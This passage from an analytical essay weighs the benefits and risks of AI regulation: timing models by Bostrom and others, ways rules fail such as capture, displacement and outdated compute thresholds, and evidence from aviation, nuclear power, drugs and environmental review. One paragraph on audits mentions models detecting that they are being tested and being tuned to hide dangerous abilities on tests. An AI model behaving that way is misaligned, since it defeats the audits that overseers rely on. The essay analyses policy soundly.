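*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and a sector that has switched may be unable to switch back. The longer society goes without a disaster, the less likely one seems. Suppose people start with a 50% belief that a disaster is coming, and expect that, if it is, it will arrive at a rate of 10% a year. After ten years without one, their belief falls to 27%.

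Let *N* and *O* be what a sector produces with the new and old technologies, and *D* the yearly damage from the new one after a disaster. The sector should switch when

*N* − *O* > *μλη* × [*O*/(*ρ* − *g*ₒ) + (*D* − *N*)/(*ρ* − *g*ₙ)].

The left side is the immediate gain. On the right, *μ* is the chance that a disaster is coming, *λ* is the rate at which it would arrive, and *η* is the chance that the sector gets stuck. The bracket is the loss if the sector gets stuck, where *ρ* is the discount rate and *g*ₒ and *g*ₙ are the growth rates of the two technologies.

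In a hypothetical sector, the new technology produces 20% more than the old one, and a disaster would cause damage equal to 1.5 times the new technology's output. Let *μ* be 5%, *λ* 10% and *η* 50%. The discount rate is 5%, and the old technology grows at 2% a year. If the new technology grows at 3% a year, the gain from switching is 0.20 times the old technology's output and the expected loss is 0.16 times, so the sector should switch. If it grows at 4%, the expected loss rises to 0.23 times, which is more than the gain, so the sector should wait.

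Faster growth can be a reason for delay. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does proportionally more damage. When growth is fast, most of the benefit also lies far in the future, so a short delay loses little of it. They conclude that society should adopt the technology slowly at first and speed up once a disaster looks unlikely.

The model's results depend heavily on two assumptions. The first is that people learn about the danger as time passes, however few sectors use the technology. Gans, who assumes that people learn from use, favours faster adoption and finds that liability after the harm often works better than restrictions in advance. The second is that delay only reduces output. The model doesn't count people who die waiting for a cure, so those who expect AI to end most deaths will think it underestimates the harm from delay.

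The model includes companies that ignore part of the harm they cause and therefore adopt the technology too fast, but its government makes no such mistake. The government can correct the companies' behaviour with a different tax for each sector. If it can't tailor the taxes, it can still improve the outcome by banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen. In the model, no company evades the tax or lobbies to change it.

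### Bostrom's surgery

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) reaches almost the opposite conclusion by counting lives. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. The average person now has about 40 years left. He supposes that superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would raise life expectancy to about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, launching raises the life expectancy of people now alive as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, the limit is 33%.

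The more useful version lets developers wait while safety research reduces the risk. Let *p* be the initial risk, *r* the rate at which research reduces it, *m*₀ the yearly death rate before the launch and *m*₁ the rate after a successful one. The best delay, in years, is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, the best delay is about eight months for an initial risk of 20%, and 9.4 years for a risk of 50%.

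These delays are short partly because of how Bostrom represents death. He gives everyone the same chance of dying each year and sets it at 2.5% so that the average person has 40 years left. That rate is more than three times the actual death rate, because most deaths come late in life. The next table compares his figure with Barnett's 0.7%, again assuming that research cuts the risk by 10% a year.

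| Initial risk | Best delay at 2.5% deaths a year | Best delay at 0.7% deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None |
| 10% | None | 5.5 years |
| 20% | 8 months | 12 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 21 years |

The last column is too high for the longer delays, because the death rate among people now alive would rise as they aged. But over the first few years a death rate of 0.7% is much closer to the truth, and using it changes Bostrom's advice to someone who puts the risk at 10% from launching at once to waiting several years.

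Bostrom also considers when a pause would help most. Once AGI exists, researchers can test the real system and use it to speed up their work, so he expects safety to improve rapidly at first and then slow down. In many of his scenarios it is best to reach AGI quickly and then pause for between a few months and a few years before using it widely. In 2024 Kokotajlo similarly guessed that a one-year pause at the right moment would bring half the benefit of a ten-year pause. When Bostrom adds safety tests, the best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. The tests help only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

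*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Its equations cover only one, that people face other dangers for longer. In one version, the death rate doubles during the pause, which makes the best pause slightly shorter. The paper denies that its models support any particular policy, partly because they leave out the other harms. A reader on LessWrong predicted that people would quote it in favour of acceleration anyway. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, already reads it as a case for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

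### Disagreements about values

Barnett and Kokotajlo accepted the same threshold but disagreed about how much a pause would reduce the risk, which is a question of fact even if nobody can answer it yet. Other questions of fact include how much medicine AI would bring, how fast safety research works and whether a government would run a pause well. Better evidence could narrow disagreement on all of these questions, but people who agreed on every answer could still want different delays.

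In Bostrom's model, if the initial risk is 50%, research reduces it by only 1% a year and every year of life counts equally, developers should launch at once. If people instead discount future years at 3%, developers should wait 29 years. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, they should again launch at once. If, in addition, each extra year of life is worth slightly less than the one before, they should wait 4.4 years. Of the three assumptions that change the answer, only the one about the quality of life after the launch is even partly factual.

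Bostrom observes that the old, sick or poor have more reason to want an early launch than the young and comfortable, so extra concern for the worst off favours speed. But some people think that a life of about 70 years is full and that later years add little. On that view, an early launch offers the old less and puts the young at risk of losing the most important part of their lives. Bostrom rejects this view, partly because old age would be very different if medicine could restore health.

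The weight given to future people has a larger effect. Shulman and Thornley cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates that, over the next century, engineered pandemics have a 3% chance of destroying humanity's long-term potential and nuclear war has a 0.1% chance. Together, these risks come to about 0.03% a year. If AI would end both dangers, someone who cares only about humanity's long-term survival should accept a one-year pause that cuts the risk from AI by just over 0.03 percentage points, less than a twentieth of Barnett's figure. Barnett rejects this way of valuing the future. He thinks morality may involve partiality towards some people, and he has no strong urge to sacrifice everyone he loves for a slightly better chance that the species survives.

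Even so, concern for the future doesn't always favour delay. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, although selfish actors would accept more. In one of Jones's calculations, *γ* is 2 and AI leads to unlimited consumption. Giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7% to 3% if AI doesn't affect mortality, but raises it from 30% to 91% if AI halves mortality, because every later generation would live longer too. Many people would object to the second result. Jones notes that his model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, and that people who consider extinction worse would accept less risk.

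Barnett also thinks that AIs with aims of their own would probably have moral value. This doesn't matter to someone who counts only people alive now. But if someone counts all future beings, and thinks a civilisation of such AIs would be worth half as much as a human one, then an AI takeover would destroy half as much value, and the 0.03 points would double to 0.06.

People also disagree about how bad tyranny would be. One commenter in the 2024 thread, Rudi C, would prefer human extinction to a stagnant totalitarian state. Suppose a strict rule cuts the chance of extinction by 3 percentage points and raises the chance of permanent tyranny by 2, so the chance of a good future rises by 1. If a good future is worth 100 and extinction 0, the rule is worthwhile for anyone who values tyranny above −50. Someone who thinks tyranny is as bad as extinction should therefore support the rule, while Rudi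 C might oppose it.

The 2 points in that example are a factual claim, and people in the thread disputed it. Ngo thought the regulation wanted by the most pessimistic people had a significant chance of leading to totalitarianism. Wei Dai, whose parents had lived under a totalitarian government, thought AGI itself made totalitarianism more likely, and supported a pause partly to gain time to prevent it. Kokotajlo expected some regulation, such as reporting requirements that would make a secret AGI project impossible, to reduce the danger. If he is right, even people who fear totalitarianism more than extinction have a reason to support such rules.

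## In what ways can regulation fail or make AI more dangerous?

The earlier examples assumed a figure for the risk a rule might add. To estimate that figure, an analyst has to know how the harm would come about, what conditions it needs and what people would see if it were happening. The failures below are listed in the order they arise, from choosing a rule's aim to revising the rule later. Four come from the stories in *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, which presents them as patterns rather than predictions. Leaving AI unregulated can also fail, and those failures need the same scrutiny.

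### Rules with the wrong aim

A government may use its power over AI for purposes other than preventing a catastrophe. Tabarrok's argument about incentives implies that politicians will restrain companies while their armed forces race ahead. AI progress would slow overall, but the most dangerous uses would speed up relative to the rest. He compares this with nuclear technology, where governments built arsenals while cracking down on civilian use. Ngo raised the possibility that governments would be worse than companies at making AI pursue the aims its developers intend.

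This failure can happen only if a government can build frontier AI itself or direct a company to do so, so Tabarrok's argument is stronger against a state-run AI project than against a rule that makes companies publish information. One sign of the failure would be a rule that exempts defence while the military trains ever larger models. A commenter, quetzal_rainbow, replied that stopping governments from working on AI would itself require a law. Another, cousin_it, thought the argument would also make democracy pointless, because representatives who followed only self-interest would obey the highest bidder.

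Campaigners can also lose control of the fear they create. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Blumenthal quoted a warning by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs, which was the senator's own biggest nightmare. Other senators asked about royalties for local news and country music. Tabarrok thinks such fear can support even nonsensical rules. The danger is greatest when a bill needs a broad coalition, and unrelated amendments would be a sign that this is happening. Campaigning for a specific rule, as Kokotajlo prefers, only partly solves the problem, because campaigners can't control how legislators use their arguments.

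A rule with a sound purpose can still target the wrong thing. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, call this regulatory mismatch. Their main example is a limit on language models to prevent biological weapons. A terrorist also needs a laboratory and materials, so stricter checks on laboratories might prevent more harm. They add that Wikipedia gave pointers similar to those a chatbot had given in a 2023 experiment, but this is weak evidence about the models of 2026. An analyst can look for mismatch by listing the steps to a disaster and checking whether the rule leaves an easier route open. This kind of mismatch mainly affects rules about misuse. If the danger is an AI system with aims of its own, there may be no outside step, such as laboratory work, to regulate instead.

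Guha and colleagues also warn that a rule's aims can conflict. A ban on open models, whose weights anyone can download, may keep them from terrorists, but it also prevents outsiders from finding the models' flaws.

### Capture and careless drafting

Regulatory capture can begin before a rule exists. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture as a policy outcome that results from industry influence and is against the public interest. This definition excludes bad rules that no company wanted and good rules that companies helped to write.

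One study drew on 17 interviews, held in early 2024, with policy experts who did not work for developers of general-purpose AI. Most of the experts feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using rules to hold back competitors, which is the kind of regulatory capture that critics of regulation usually have in mind, and two of those three doubted that it was happening. One said that developers' products were not yet commercially successful enough for them to seek such protection, which was truer then than it is now.

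The experts most often mentioned agenda-setting, or influencing what legislators discuss (15 interviews). For example, companies may argue that any regulation would let China win, or publish voluntary safety policies that become the template for a law. Lobbying and other direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, influencing academics in 10, and withholding or selectively releasing information in 9. Most of the experts didn't think American AI policy was already captured.

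These counts show what worries experts, not how far companies have changed any law. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) found 249 instances of 27 capture mechanisms in 100 news articles, but they also don't claim to measure how much capture occurs. They treat "regulation stifles innovation" as a story that companies use to justify capture. The claim may be true of a particular rule, so a company's saying so is weak evidence of capture.

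*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether companies overwhelm officials with technical material when an agency asks for public comments. The researchers examined 2,664 comments on 40 American proposals and requests for information about AI, and found that businesses supplied less evidence than other groups in comments of the same length. This is reassuring about public comments, but private meetings leave no comparable record to examine.

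AI companies could capture a regulator, and so could people whose incomes AI threatens. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives teachers, doctors and lawyers as examples. If these groups had the most influence over a safety agency, it might spend its time restricting useful services instead of dangerous models.

Regulatory capture is easier when officials depend on companies for expertise. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially vulnerable to capture because it changes fast, companies know far more than regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources. One sign of capture would be a late change to a bill that benefits the company that asked for it and has no independent support. The fear that companies will weaken a rule is a poor reason to have no rule, since a rule with no force changes little unless people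 mistake it for protection. Capture does more damage when a rule restrains small developers and spares large ones. Kokotajlo worried about a "selective pause" of this kind, and saw some appeal in calling for a full pause because a simple rule is harder to corrupt.

A law can also be badly drafted without any lobbying. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that this duty depends on one definition whose scope is legally uncertain. If companies can read such a definition narrowly, regulators may learn of few incidents. If journalists uncovered incidents that companies had not reported, that would reveal the problem, and officials could fix it with clearer guidance.

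### Weak enforcement and false reassurance

An agency without enough skilled staff has to trust what companies tell it. Guha and colleagues report that fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs entered public service in 2022. They also cite a study which found that almost 55% of the clinical trials it examined broke the law on reporting results, and that officials avoided punishing anyone. An analyst can track how many filings the agency checks.

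Staff shortages matter less when a law's main duties cover only a few companies, as SB 53's do. Guha and colleagues recommend incident reporting, which needs relatively few officials, and outside audits, provided that the auditors don't depend on the companies they check. They oppose a single AI agency because at least eight agencies already regulate AI products.

Officials who can't judge the substance of an application may favour applicants whose paperwork looks familiar. In one of the 2023 stories, an agency keeps refusing a small group's requests for computing power to study how AI models work inside. It approves huge requests from leading AI companies and defence contractors, which have long-standing relations with the government and whose applications fit the standard form. This can happen only if developers or researchers need permission to proceed. If it were happening, small applicants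 would wait longer or be refused more often than large ones, even when their requests were no riskier. A simple remedy is to exempt small experiments, although large safety experiments would still need approval.

A rule can also make people feel safer than they are. Suppose audits catch and block 60% of dangerous models, and the other 40% reach the market with a certificate. If the certificate makes users and officials so careless that each of these models becomes more than 2.5 times as likely to cause a disaster, the audits have increased the danger. False reassurance is mostly a problem with poor audits, because this threshold is only 1.25 times when audits catch 20% of dangerous models, but 10 times when they catch 90%.

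Audits are less reliable when models can tell that they are being tested, and models are increasingly able to do so. Guha and colleagues warn that developers might also adjust a model to fail a test of dangerous abilities while keeping the abilities. Signs of false reassurance would include companies cutting their own testing after passing an audit and officials citing the pass as proof of safety. Kokotajlo's proposed reporting rule would offer some protection by requiring companies to publish their reasons for believing that their AI has the intended goals, so that outsiders could see if the reasons were weak.

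### How companies respond

In another of the 2023 stories, Alice works on a company's safety team and suspects that a new model has dangerous abilities that the official tests missed. Her manager orders her to drop the question and instead fix a legal problem that arose because the model is slightly worse than the previous one at recognising people with facial tattoos or piercings.

The damage depends on whether the company hires more people. Suppose it has 100 safety researchers, and compliance takes 30 people, each contributing a fifth as much to safety as someone doing ordinary safety research. If the company moves 30 researchers to compliance, it is left with the equivalent of 76 researchers. If it hires 30 more people instead, it has the equivalent of 106. This failure happens only if specialists are scarce and the official tests miss the real danger, and it would be visible in a company's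 staff records. The story also leaves unclear what would have happened without the law. Alice has had two months to investigate and her manager's boss is impatient, so without the law the company might have released the model sooner.

Companies can also avoid a rule by describing their products differently. *Upcoming AI regulations are likely to make for an unsafer world* predicts that companies will present dangerous new models as slightly improved old ones to avoid costly recertification, and compares this with Boeing's 737 MAX. Companies have a strong incentive to do this when a new certificate costs far more than an update and the regulator relies on the company's own description. An unusually large jump in test scores between versions that supposedly differ only slightly would reveal the mislabelling.

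Regulators can respond by using a model's tested abilities, rather than its product name, to decide when it needs a new review. Guha and colleagues explain that this is still difficult because a model can gain abilities after release through extra training, better prompts or connections to other software. Officials therefore have to decide which changes require a new review. If every small change needs approval, companies may delay updates that fix safety problems.

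A regulation hasn't always failed when companies change their products to avoid it. When the United States banned exports of powerful chips to China, Nvidia designed slower ones just below the limit. Guha and colleagues note that regulators have to judge whether such changes defeat the rule or achieve its purpose.

### Effects on rivals

Displacement happens when a regulated activity moves to places, firms or forms that the rule does not cover. In the third story from 2023, a frightening film leads the United States to shut down its AI companies and ban all but the smallest clusters of advanced chips. Researchers leave for India and Australia, and China continues developing AI. Within one to four years the danger returns, now in countries that care less about safety. The safety research done in America during that time is useless because it used weak systems.

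Regulation can make AI more dangerous by pushing development to countries where it is riskier. This requires capable rivals, researchers who can move, and a home government that can't influence the countries they move to. Suppose that AI development at home carries a 4% risk of catastrophe, a rule cuts this to 2%, and the same work abroad would carry an 8% risk. If risk is proportional to the amount of work, the rule reduces total risk as long as less than a third of the work moves. Early signs of this shift would be researchers changing countries and companies building new data centres abroad.

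The story is about an extreme ban, and a reporting rule would give companies much less reason to leave. A country with many customers can also apply its rules to any model sold there. Those rules wouldn't stop a foreign company from developing a dangerous model for its own use, so strict rules still need export controls or an international agreement.

The fourth story has nearly the opposite outcome. A law forbids anyone to train models above a compute threshold without a licence, which eliminates useful open models. Everyone then has to buy AI from a few large companies, and three of them eventually produce more than half of what America manufactures. Compliance costs can concentrate the market in this way because they fall hardest on small developers. A $10 million cost adds 1% to a billion-dollar training run but a third to a $30 million one. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment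 Problem*, which summarises work by Guha and colleagues, warns that licensing could also hinder useful safety research.

This failure can occur only if small or open developers could compete without the rule. One of Wei and colleagues' experts doubted that they could, because training runs cost so much anyway. An analyst could check whether small developers, especially those just above the threshold, leave the market faster after the rule than before it. Exempting smaller companies from the most expensive duties would help prevent this. Concentration also affects safety, because fewer companies would be racing each other but each would have more power.

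### Rules that age

A threshold that identifies dangerous models today may miss them later. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), thresholds based on training compute work only if advanced models require large clusters of chips that governments can monitor, and if models below the threshold are harmless.

Developers could break the first condition by spreading training across many small clusters. The second condition weakens as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third every year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take about 10²⁵ in two years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists other ways around a threshold, such as training a small model to imitate a large one. A model can also become more capable by using more compute when it answers a question, and *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that none of the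 threshold laws it reviews imposes a duty based on that use.

A threshold is out of date once models below it match the abilities that originally justified it. Regulators can lower the threshold, but then they have to watch more developers. *The Closing Window* suggests capping the memory of unmonitored clusters or lowering their size limit, and acknowledges that a lower size limit would make monitoring more intrusive. A threshold also does less harm when it is used as a first filter rather than as a definition of danger, provided officials can examine a model below it when they have reason to.

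Supporters see weak rules, such as a duty to publish a safety plan, as a step towards stronger ones. Weak rules can help governments learn who is able to build advanced AI, establish an agency that could later enforce stricter rules, and bring alarming behaviour to light. Whistleblower protection, for example, costs little and might lead an employee to reveal that a company was ignoring its own safety tests.

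Opponents fear that legislators will pass a weak rule and consider the matter settled. Campaigning for a weak rule may also leave less time to campaign for a stronger one, though issuing a statement of support takes very little time. Most frontier developers already publish safety plans, so requiring them to may change little, or may encourage them to promise less.

The evidence is mixed on whether weak rules make strong ones more or less likely. Strong rules have followed weak ones in some cases and not in others, and where they did, growing public concern may have caused both. In 1983 the psychologist Arthur Beaman and colleagues combined studies of the "foot-in-the-door" effect, in which people who agree to a small request become more willing to agree to a large one. The results were inconsistent and sometimes showed the opposite effect, and the studies tested individuals rather than legislatures.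 If legislators cite an existing weak law as their reason for voting against a stricter one, that would suggest the weak law reduced support for strict rules, unless those legislators would have opposed a strict law anyway.

### What can go wrong without rules

Competition can make companies take risks that none of them wants. Suppose two companies are equally likely to build a powerful AI first. The winner gains 100 points if there is no disaster, and the chance of a disaster is 10%, so each company expects 45 points. If one company spent three months on tests that halve its own risk, its chance of winning would drop to 20% and its expected gain to 19 points. If a rule made both companies run the tests, each would expect 47.5 points, minus the cost of the tests, and the risk of disaster would fall to 5%.

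This kind of race only happens when the reward for being first is large and companies can't rely on each other's promises. Shorter testing periods before release would be a sign of one. Winter and Bullock accept that companies have strong reasons to avoid disasters, which would ruin their reputations and bring stricter laws. They also accept that companies' voluntary commitments partly reflect real concern. But competition can still make companies invest too little in safety. The same logic applies to countries, as Abiri argued. The best reply from opponents of regulation is that a national rule can't bind a foreign rival. In the example, a rule that covered only one of the companies would leave that company with 19 points.

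Without a reporting rule, the public may not know what the most advanced systems can do. A company might keep its best model for internal use, to hide its progress from competitors or avoid alarming the government. Outsiders might still find out from a sudden improvement in the company's products or from a whistleblower. Experts in Wei and colleagues' study complained that OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about earlier models. Companies sometimes give outsiders access, as Anthropic did with METR, but they can choose when and how much to show. Publishing every capability would help rivals and criminals, so some reports should go only to a government agency.

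A company can also impose risks on people who have no say in its decisions. Suppose a company worth $500 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. Removing that risk would be worth $10 billion to society but at most $500 million to the company's owners, who can't lose more than the company is worth. A sign of this problem would be a company refusing safety measures that cost less than the expected harm to outsiders.

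When cousin_it objected that companies care only about the next quarter's profit, Tabarrok compared them to a farmer about to retire, who won't exhaust the soil because that would lower the price of the farm. Owners of companies likewise care about the distant future because it affects what they can sell their shares for. This is a good answer to the complaint about short horizons, but a share price doesn't include losses that fall on other people. Liability law can transfer some of those losses to the company, up to the amount that it or its insurers can pay.

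Finally, a country without rules may pass bad ones in a panic. *Law Proofing the Future* argues that lawmakers who rush to protect the public from a new technology may expose it to capture. Broughel borrows the phrase "Ready! Fire! Aim!" from a former head of the Environmental Protection Agency to describe rules that officials adopt before they understand the problem. He is warning against acting now, but the risk of hasty rules is also a reason to prepare before a crisis. The danger is greatest if a disaster is alarming but survivable and nobody has a careful bill ready.

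Waiting for a disaster before regulating doesn't always lead to bad rules. Birhane and colleagues recount that thalidomide, an inadequately tested drug, caused thousands of birth defects and deaths, which led to a reform of drug safety. But the harm was enormous, and if AI caused human extinction, nobody would be left to learn from it.

### Which failures exclude one another

The next table shows which rules each failure threatens most. For each failure, the last column lists others that are unlikely to be severe at the same time, though a badly designed law could produce milder forms of both.

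| Failure | Most exposed rules | Hard to combine with |
|---|---|---|
| Military aims | Licensing, or a moratorium with a defence exemption | Displacement abroad |
| Fear used for other ends | Any rule that needs a broad coalition | None |
| Wrong target | Licensing, compute thresholds | None |
| Capture that weakens a rule | Disclosure, audits, liability | Displacement, diverted safety staff |
| Capture that shuts out newcomers | Licensing | Displacement of the largest companies |
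| Unclear definitions | Incident reporting | None |
| Too few skilled officials | Licensing, audits | Displacement |
| Favour for familiar applicants | Licensing | Displacement of the largest companies |
| False reassurance | Audits, licensing | None |
| Diverted safety staff | Audits, licensing | Capture that weakens the rule |
| New models passed off as updates | Licensing, audits | Displacement |
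| Displacement abroad | Moratorium, licensing | Concentration at home, easy evasion |
| Concentration in a few companies | Licensing | Displacement, a race among many companies |
| Outdated thresholds | Any rule that uses them | Concentration, if small developers escape the rule |
| Weak rules that use up support | Disclosure, incident reporting | Panic after a disaster |
| Racing | No rule | Concentration in one company |
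| Hidden capabilities | No rule, or rules only for released models | None |
| Harm to outsiders | No rule, or liability that companies can't pay | None |
| Panic after a disaster | No rule at first, then a moratorium | Weak rules that use up support |

Displacement appears often in the last column because it happens only when a rule restricts companies in practice. A company that can weaken a rule or easily evade it has little reason to move abroad.

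Some of the stories in the 2023 post are mutually exclusive on purpose, but its author strongly expected more than one of the patterns to appear if heavy regulation passed. A critic who lists failures that exclude one another may still be right that a rule is dangerous. If two failures each have a 30% chance and can't both happen, there is a 60% chance that one of them occurs. If they were independent, the chance of at least one would be 51%, including a 9% chance of both.

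When two failures exclude each other, the rule is also harder to repair, because a change that prevents one may cause the other. If a legislature softens a licensing law to keep companies from leaving, the law may become weak enough for them to ignore. If it exempts small developers to limit market concentration, the law will miss a growing number of dangerous models as training becomes cheaper. An analyst who proposes a fix therefore has to estimate the rule's effects again with the fix in place.

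## How often has regulation failed in these ways in other fields?

Nobody has studied enough fields in the same way to give an overall failure rate for regulation. Supporters of AI regulation cite aviation, where flying became very safe under strict rules, while critics cite nuclear power or environmental review, where they think rules have blocked useful projects. Researchers have studied these fields closely enough to test some of these claims.

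### Aviation

Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that the worldwide risk of dying on a passenger flight fell from 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22. At 4 billion boardings a year, the old rate would mean about 11,400 deaths a year and the new one about 290. The study can't show how much of the fall regulators caused, because it has no comparison group of unregulated airlines. Engines, radar and flight simulators improved over the same years, and airlines have their own reasons to avoid crashes.

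The type of regulation also matters. When Congress stopped controlling American air fares and routes in 1978, it left the safety rules in place, and accident rates kept falling.

The best-known failure involved the Boeing 737 MAX. Two crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down. The Federal Aviation Administration had let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work. After the first crash, the agency's analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but the agency let the aircraft keep flying. A House committee that investigated the crashes blamed both Boeing and the agency's excessive delegation.

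If regulation accounts for more than about 3% of the long-run improvement in safety, it saves more lives every year than were lost in the two 737 MAX crashes. The crashes are therefore weak evidence against certification, though they strongly support keeping inspectors independent of the companies they inspect. The FRONTIER Act's outside verifiers would improve on Boeing's arrangement, but each developer would hire its own verifier, so verifiers could face some of the same pressure.

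### Nuclear power

Jessica Lovering and colleagues (2016) collected construction costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all those ever built. Costs rose steeply in the United States, rose much more slowly in many other countries, and fell in South Korea. This shows that nuclear power doesn't inevitably become more expensive, but the comparison doesn't separate the effects of regulation from those of other national differences.

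In a 2020 study, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues broke down the construction costs of American nuclear plants. Over half of the increase in costs between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs such as supervising workers. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that increase.

American utilities completed none of the reactors they ordered between 1974 and the end of the century. Strict rules contributed, but so did high interest rates and slower growth in electricity demand than utilities had expected. The AI Now Institute's *Reject AI as Justification to Roll Back Nuclear Energy Regulations* says that reactors usually take ten to twenty years to develop. It gives this as a reason not to rush reactors for data centres, though critics of regulation would cite the same figure as evidence that regulation causes delay.

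The critics' best evidence is about what replaces nuclear power. Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated in 2007 that coal power in Europe killed about 25 people per terawatt-hour, mostly through air pollution, and nuclear power fewer than 0.1. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany closed about half of its nuclear capacity. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha used hourly data from power plants to estimate what would have happened without the closures. They found that coal replaced much of the lost power, and in an early version of the study they estimated that the closures caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year. This is good evidence against closing working reactors in a country that still burns coal. It is weaker evidence against ordinary safety rules, which may be one reason the nuclear death rate is so low.

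The American regulator's history is also relevant to regulatory capture. Just Security, a law and policy site, explains that Congress created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975 because its predecessor had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. It warns that the Trump administration's transfer of licensing authority to the Department of Energy could bring back that conflict of interest. A government that wants to win an AI race would face a similar conflict if the same department promoted and licensed AI.

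### Drug approval

An American official, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve thalidomide, so the United States largely escaped the birth defects it caused elsewhere. In 1962 Congress also required companies to prove that new drugs worked. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching the American market then fell from about 40 a year to 16. But new drugs also became rarer in Britain, which had no such requirement at the time, so the law probably explains only part of the fall.

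Later researchers tried to weigh delay against harm. A 1992 law let the Food and Drug Administration charge companies fees to fund faster reviews. Tomas Philipson, Ernst Berndt and colleagues estimated in 2005 that earlier access to drugs was worth between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They put the loss from drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons at no more than 56,000 years. They estimated the gain indirectly, by converting the economic value of earlier access into years of life. The study compares fast reviews with slow ones, so it doesn't show that patients would be better off with no reviews.

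A regulator can be too strict about some products and too lax about others. The usual standard for drug trials allows a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that doesn't work. Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat weighed the harm of approving an ineffective drug against the harm of rejecting an effective one, and calculated that the best figure was 24–28% for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal, and 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer. They could do this because doctors know roughly how deadly each disease is, but nobody has comparable figures for AI models.

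### Environmental review

The National Environmental Policy Act, which became law in 1970, makes American federal agencies study the environmental effects of a project before they approve or fund it. Tabarrok cites it as a law that backfired, arguing that environmentalists got the legal powers they asked for and governments then repurposed them. Several critics of AI regulation go further and claim that the act exempts oil and gas while burdening clean energy.

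There are three levels of review. An environmental impact statement is the most demanding, and an environmental assessment is shorter. A categorical exclusion lets an agency skip both for a type of action that normally has no significant effect.

The claim about oil and gas comes from section 390 of the Energy Policy Act of 2005, which the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Categorical Exclusions Under the National Environmental Policy Act* (2025) reproduces. It creates a presumption that an exclusion applies to five oil and gas activities on federal land:

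- disturbing less than five acres, within limits on the total for the lease and after an earlier study of the site
- drilling where someone has drilled in the past five years
- drilling in a developed field, if a plan or review from the past five years foresaw it
- laying a pipeline in a corridor that an agency approved in the past five years
- maintaining a minor activity, apart from major construction or renovation

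The activities remain subject to the act, and the presumption can be rebutted. But Congress did help the industry, because an agency can only create exclusions for activities that are normally harmless, and Congress doesn't face that limit when it writes an exclusion into a statute. The environmental law group Earthjustice also objects that the Interior Department has kept an exclusion for offshore oil and gas exploration and development in the Gulf of Mexico.

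Clean energy projects also receive exclusions. The Department of Energy's *Categorical Exclusion (CX) Determinations By CX* lists solar panels and wind turbines alongside wells and pipelines. *NEPA by the Numbers* (Zapatka and Landau, 2026) analysed about 32,000 reviews of energy projects and found that 91% were exclusions. Most reviews were exclusions for both fossil fuels and clean energy. The paper's totals seem to imply that about 6% of clean energy reviews went beyond an exclusion, compared with roughly 14% of fossil fuel reviews. This comparison is rough because many exclusions cover research grants or paperwork, and several agencies' records are incomplete.

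The critics' claim is therefore wrong as stated, though large clean energy projects can still face long reviews. The median impact statement took 33 months for clean energy overall and 21 months for solar. About 95% of solar capacity is on private land, where the act usually doesn't apply. Zapatka and Landau did not test whether the act caused delays.

The law has also changed since critics began using this example. In 2023 Congress set deadlines of one year for an assessment and two years for most impact statements. The White House's environmental council withdrew its central regulations in April 2025, and the Department of Energy (2025) then moved most of its own procedures into guidance, citing a Supreme Court ruling that the act is "purely procedural". In July 2026 it issued a further version, *National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) Implementing Procedures*. According to the Clean Air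 Task Force's *National Environmental Policy Act*, procedures now differ between agencies as a result. Congress has also granted some true exemptions, including one for certain microchip factories.

Tabarrok's broader point still holds, but in a weaker form. A different Congress granted the favour to oil and gas 35 years after the original act, and that Congress could have helped the industry even if the act had never passed.

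### Data protection

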